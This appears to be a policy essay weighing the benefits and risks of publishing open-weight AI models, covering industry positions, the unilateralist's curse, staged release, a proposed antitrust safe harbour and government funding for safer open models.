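Running a large model no longer requires a data centre. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits within the combined maximum of 1,024 gigabytes. This benefits users such as small clinics, but it also means that regulators cannot rely on cloud companies to enforce rules on the model's use, because users need not rent machines from them.

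Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every business that had built on them lost access. A developer cannot withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded. The companies that signed the letter Microsoft published in July argue that an organisation that adapts an open-weight model to its work can keep what it has built, even if it changes provider.

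Openness also lowers prices, because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing. The July letter's signatories add that organisations could reserve expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and run cheaper ones for everything else. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes that these are arguments, not reports of actual savings.

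Much safety research requires access to a model's weights. For example, researchers could not run tampering experiments like those of O'Brien and colleagues through an API that returns only the model's answers.

The most ambitious argument is about power. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same is true of hacking, where one person with an unmatched AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to secure their systems. On this view, the most dangerous outcome is a lab that trains a powerful model and keeps it private.

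The argument appeals to people who distrust Meta. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against the company for years, dismissed much of Zuckerberg's letter as self-serving but agreed that open source AI is vital for preventing "a future in which oligarchs control everything". On safety, the July signatories similarly argue that a few closed models would become single points of failure whose faults outsiders can't see.

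Stricter safety tests address this argument less well than the others. A test can establish whether a model helps with a pathogen, but not whether four companies should control the most useful technology in the economy. Even so, the argument supports wide access more clearly than publishing every set of weights. Meta seems to accept this distinction, since it offers Muse Wonder widely but does not publish the weights.

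### The case for restraint

The basic argument for caution is that a developer that waits too long can still publish a model's weights later, but one that publishes too early can't recall them. Waiting therefore has value when better information is on its way, even if release will probably turn out to be fine.

The other difficulty is that one company decides for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a model of about the same ability, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

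1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic developer determines the outcome, however cautious the other nine are. The true figure would be lower because the developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors would overlap. But commercial pressure pushes all of them in the same direction, which would raise the figure.

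The unilateralist's curse also limits what one company can achieve by holding back a model. If another developer will publish an equally capable model anyway, holding back protects people only until then. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for a shared test, which replaces ten separate judgements with one, than for voluntary restraint by a single lab.

Zuckerberg's analogy with lawyers also fits some dangers better than others. Opposing lawyers do the same kind of work, so equal tools leave them evenly matched, but in biology attack and defence are very different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

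Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials instead of knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and "adjust our strategy" if harmful cases appear. The first two proposals are good whatever happens with open weights. The third assumes that the company can still adjust, which it can do with Muse Wonder but not with Muse Spark Open.

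### Who wants what

Kimi K3 prompted the July letter. Its debut unsettled Silicon Valley while the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft published the letter on 24 July, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

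The signatories call for rigorous evaluation and for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". People who want a review before release disagree with that last condition, because once a model has caused harm in the world, its weights may be impossible to recall. The two sides are fairly close if a laboratory demonstration of harm counts.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both still depend on selling closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. A few days earlier, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united against open models. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it changed its mind, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model or accept a particular rule.

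Anthropic set out its conditions on 27 July, in a post by Amodei. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless as a safety measure, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of capable models, whether open or closed, along with strict controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. He rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he would settle both questions by testing. He adds that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

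Anthropic's position is less restrictive than its critics have suggested, but two of Amodei's three measures would directly slow the Chinese labs that produce most of the strongest open-weight models. Those labs need chips, and some allegedly train their models on Claude's answers. Amodei defends both measures on national security grounds. He says his main fear is an authoritarian state having the most powerful AI, and that whether a Chinese model is open is irrelevant to that fear.

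Nvidia also opposes blanket bans and wants regulators to concentrate on specific risks and misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Its condition is much looser than Anthropic's. The State of AI reported that Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share the July letter, writing that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs a model, so it benefits when more organisations run their own.

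Meta would replace a fixed review period with early access. Zuckerberg proposes that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of a model during training, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. He admits that a longer delay is sometimes worthwhile when an American lab is far enough ahead. The idea suits open-weight models well because the government would see them before their weights were released. But an unfinished model can be much less capable than the final one, and Zuckerberg doesn't say what would happen if officials found something alarming.

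MacCarthy goes furthest among those who want frontier open models tested, since he would let the government ban a model that fails.

### A safe harbour in exchange for tested releases

The leading labs are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without facing charges of collusion. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that, in return, labs that use the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

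The proposal has two strengths. It gives closed labs a reason to publish their models, which they now lack; they withhold even old models, partly for fear of distillation. It also has every model independently tested before release, without needing a licensing law. If the schedule ran six months or more behind the frontier, the published models would often add little to what attackers could already download.

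The protection covers cooperation between companies, so a developer could presumably still be sued over harm its model caused. It would also do nothing about companies that have no use for an American antitrust exemption, such as Moonshot or a start-up that publishes everything.

Much would depend on what happens when a model fails the evaluation. If failure carried no penalty, a lab that would prefer to keep its models closed could make little effort to prepare a safe version, fail, and keep its legal protection. If the law punished failure, the lab and the public officials who want American models would press the evaluators to pass the model. Congress would have to decide who pays the evaluators, whether they test altered versions, and how many failures a lab may have before it loses the safe harbour.

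### Staged and delayed release

Under staged release, a developer first runs the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It then released successively larger versions until November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two graduate students had published their own copy of the largest model.

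Recent stages have been shorter. Moonshot planned 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, Z.ai took two weeks with GLM-5.3, and Meta took about ten weeks with Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI published gpt-oss without any hosted stage. The length of the stage has little obvious connection with danger, since GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than GPT-2 but had a shorter stage.

A rule requiring a hosted stage would be relatively easy for developers to accept, because only they can sell the model during that stage. It would be harder for a research group without servers, though the group could ask a hosting company to run the model. The rule would need to specify what the developer must learn before ending the stage. Otherwise, the stage is only a waiting period, and the company will end it when a competitor publishes.

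A developer can also tie the delay to the state of the world's defences. It might withhold the weights until software makers have fixed the flaws that the model can find, or until hospitals have installed the updates. This suits the purpose of the delay better than a fixed number of days does.

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders extra time only until another developer publishes comparable weights. Suppose an American company has a model ready, and a foreign lab will publish equally capable weights in five months. A three-month delay would give defenders three extra months, but a one-year delay would give them only five, because equivalent weights would already be public for the remaining seven. A sensible rule would therefore end the delay as soon as comparable weights are public.

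Delaying release until defences catch up works best for hacking, where defenders can fix a known list of flaws in weeks or months. It works badly for pathogens. If Amodei is right that a biological defence takes years, the delay would be indefinite, and it would be more honest for a law to call it a ban. Somebody would also have to judge when the defences were good enough. Developers that want to publish shouldn't decide this alone, but an official might never approve a release for fear of being blamed.

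### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin would use money instead of restrictions. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, a government promise to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. The government would publish performance and safety standards and pay any American lab whose open-weight model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be in the tens of billions of dollars.

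He also wants agencies that benefit most from customised or self-hosted models to prefer secure American open-weight ones, which would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. He suggests that closed labs sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the closed models' answers. A useful side effect might be that models trained on a filtered model's answers don't pick up its hacking skills, as perhaps happened with Kimi K3.

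Hedlin argues more broadly that the United States is well placed to invent safeguards that are hard to remove and to spread them through its own releases, because it has the researchers and about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. He compares this to American help with nuclear safety in the Soviet Union. If the United States had its own frontier open models, a proposal it made to China would also be more credible, because the terms would bind both countries.

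Funding avoids most of the legal problems of a ban, and nobody has to take part. But the government needs a way to measure the safety it pays for, and researchers don't yet have a trusted test of whether a safeguard survives tampering. With a weak standard, taxpayers would spend billions on capable models whose refusals someone could remove in an afternoon. The government would do better to fund the test first, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and make the large commitment afterwards.

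Even a very good American model would protect people only from misuse of that model. Businesses might adopt it for its price and quality, but attackers can keep using the least protected model available. Public funding could still help against attackers indirectly if Chinese developers copied the safeguards. They might do so readily if the methods were free and did not reduce performance, since Z.ai has already helped write a risk framework for open weights.
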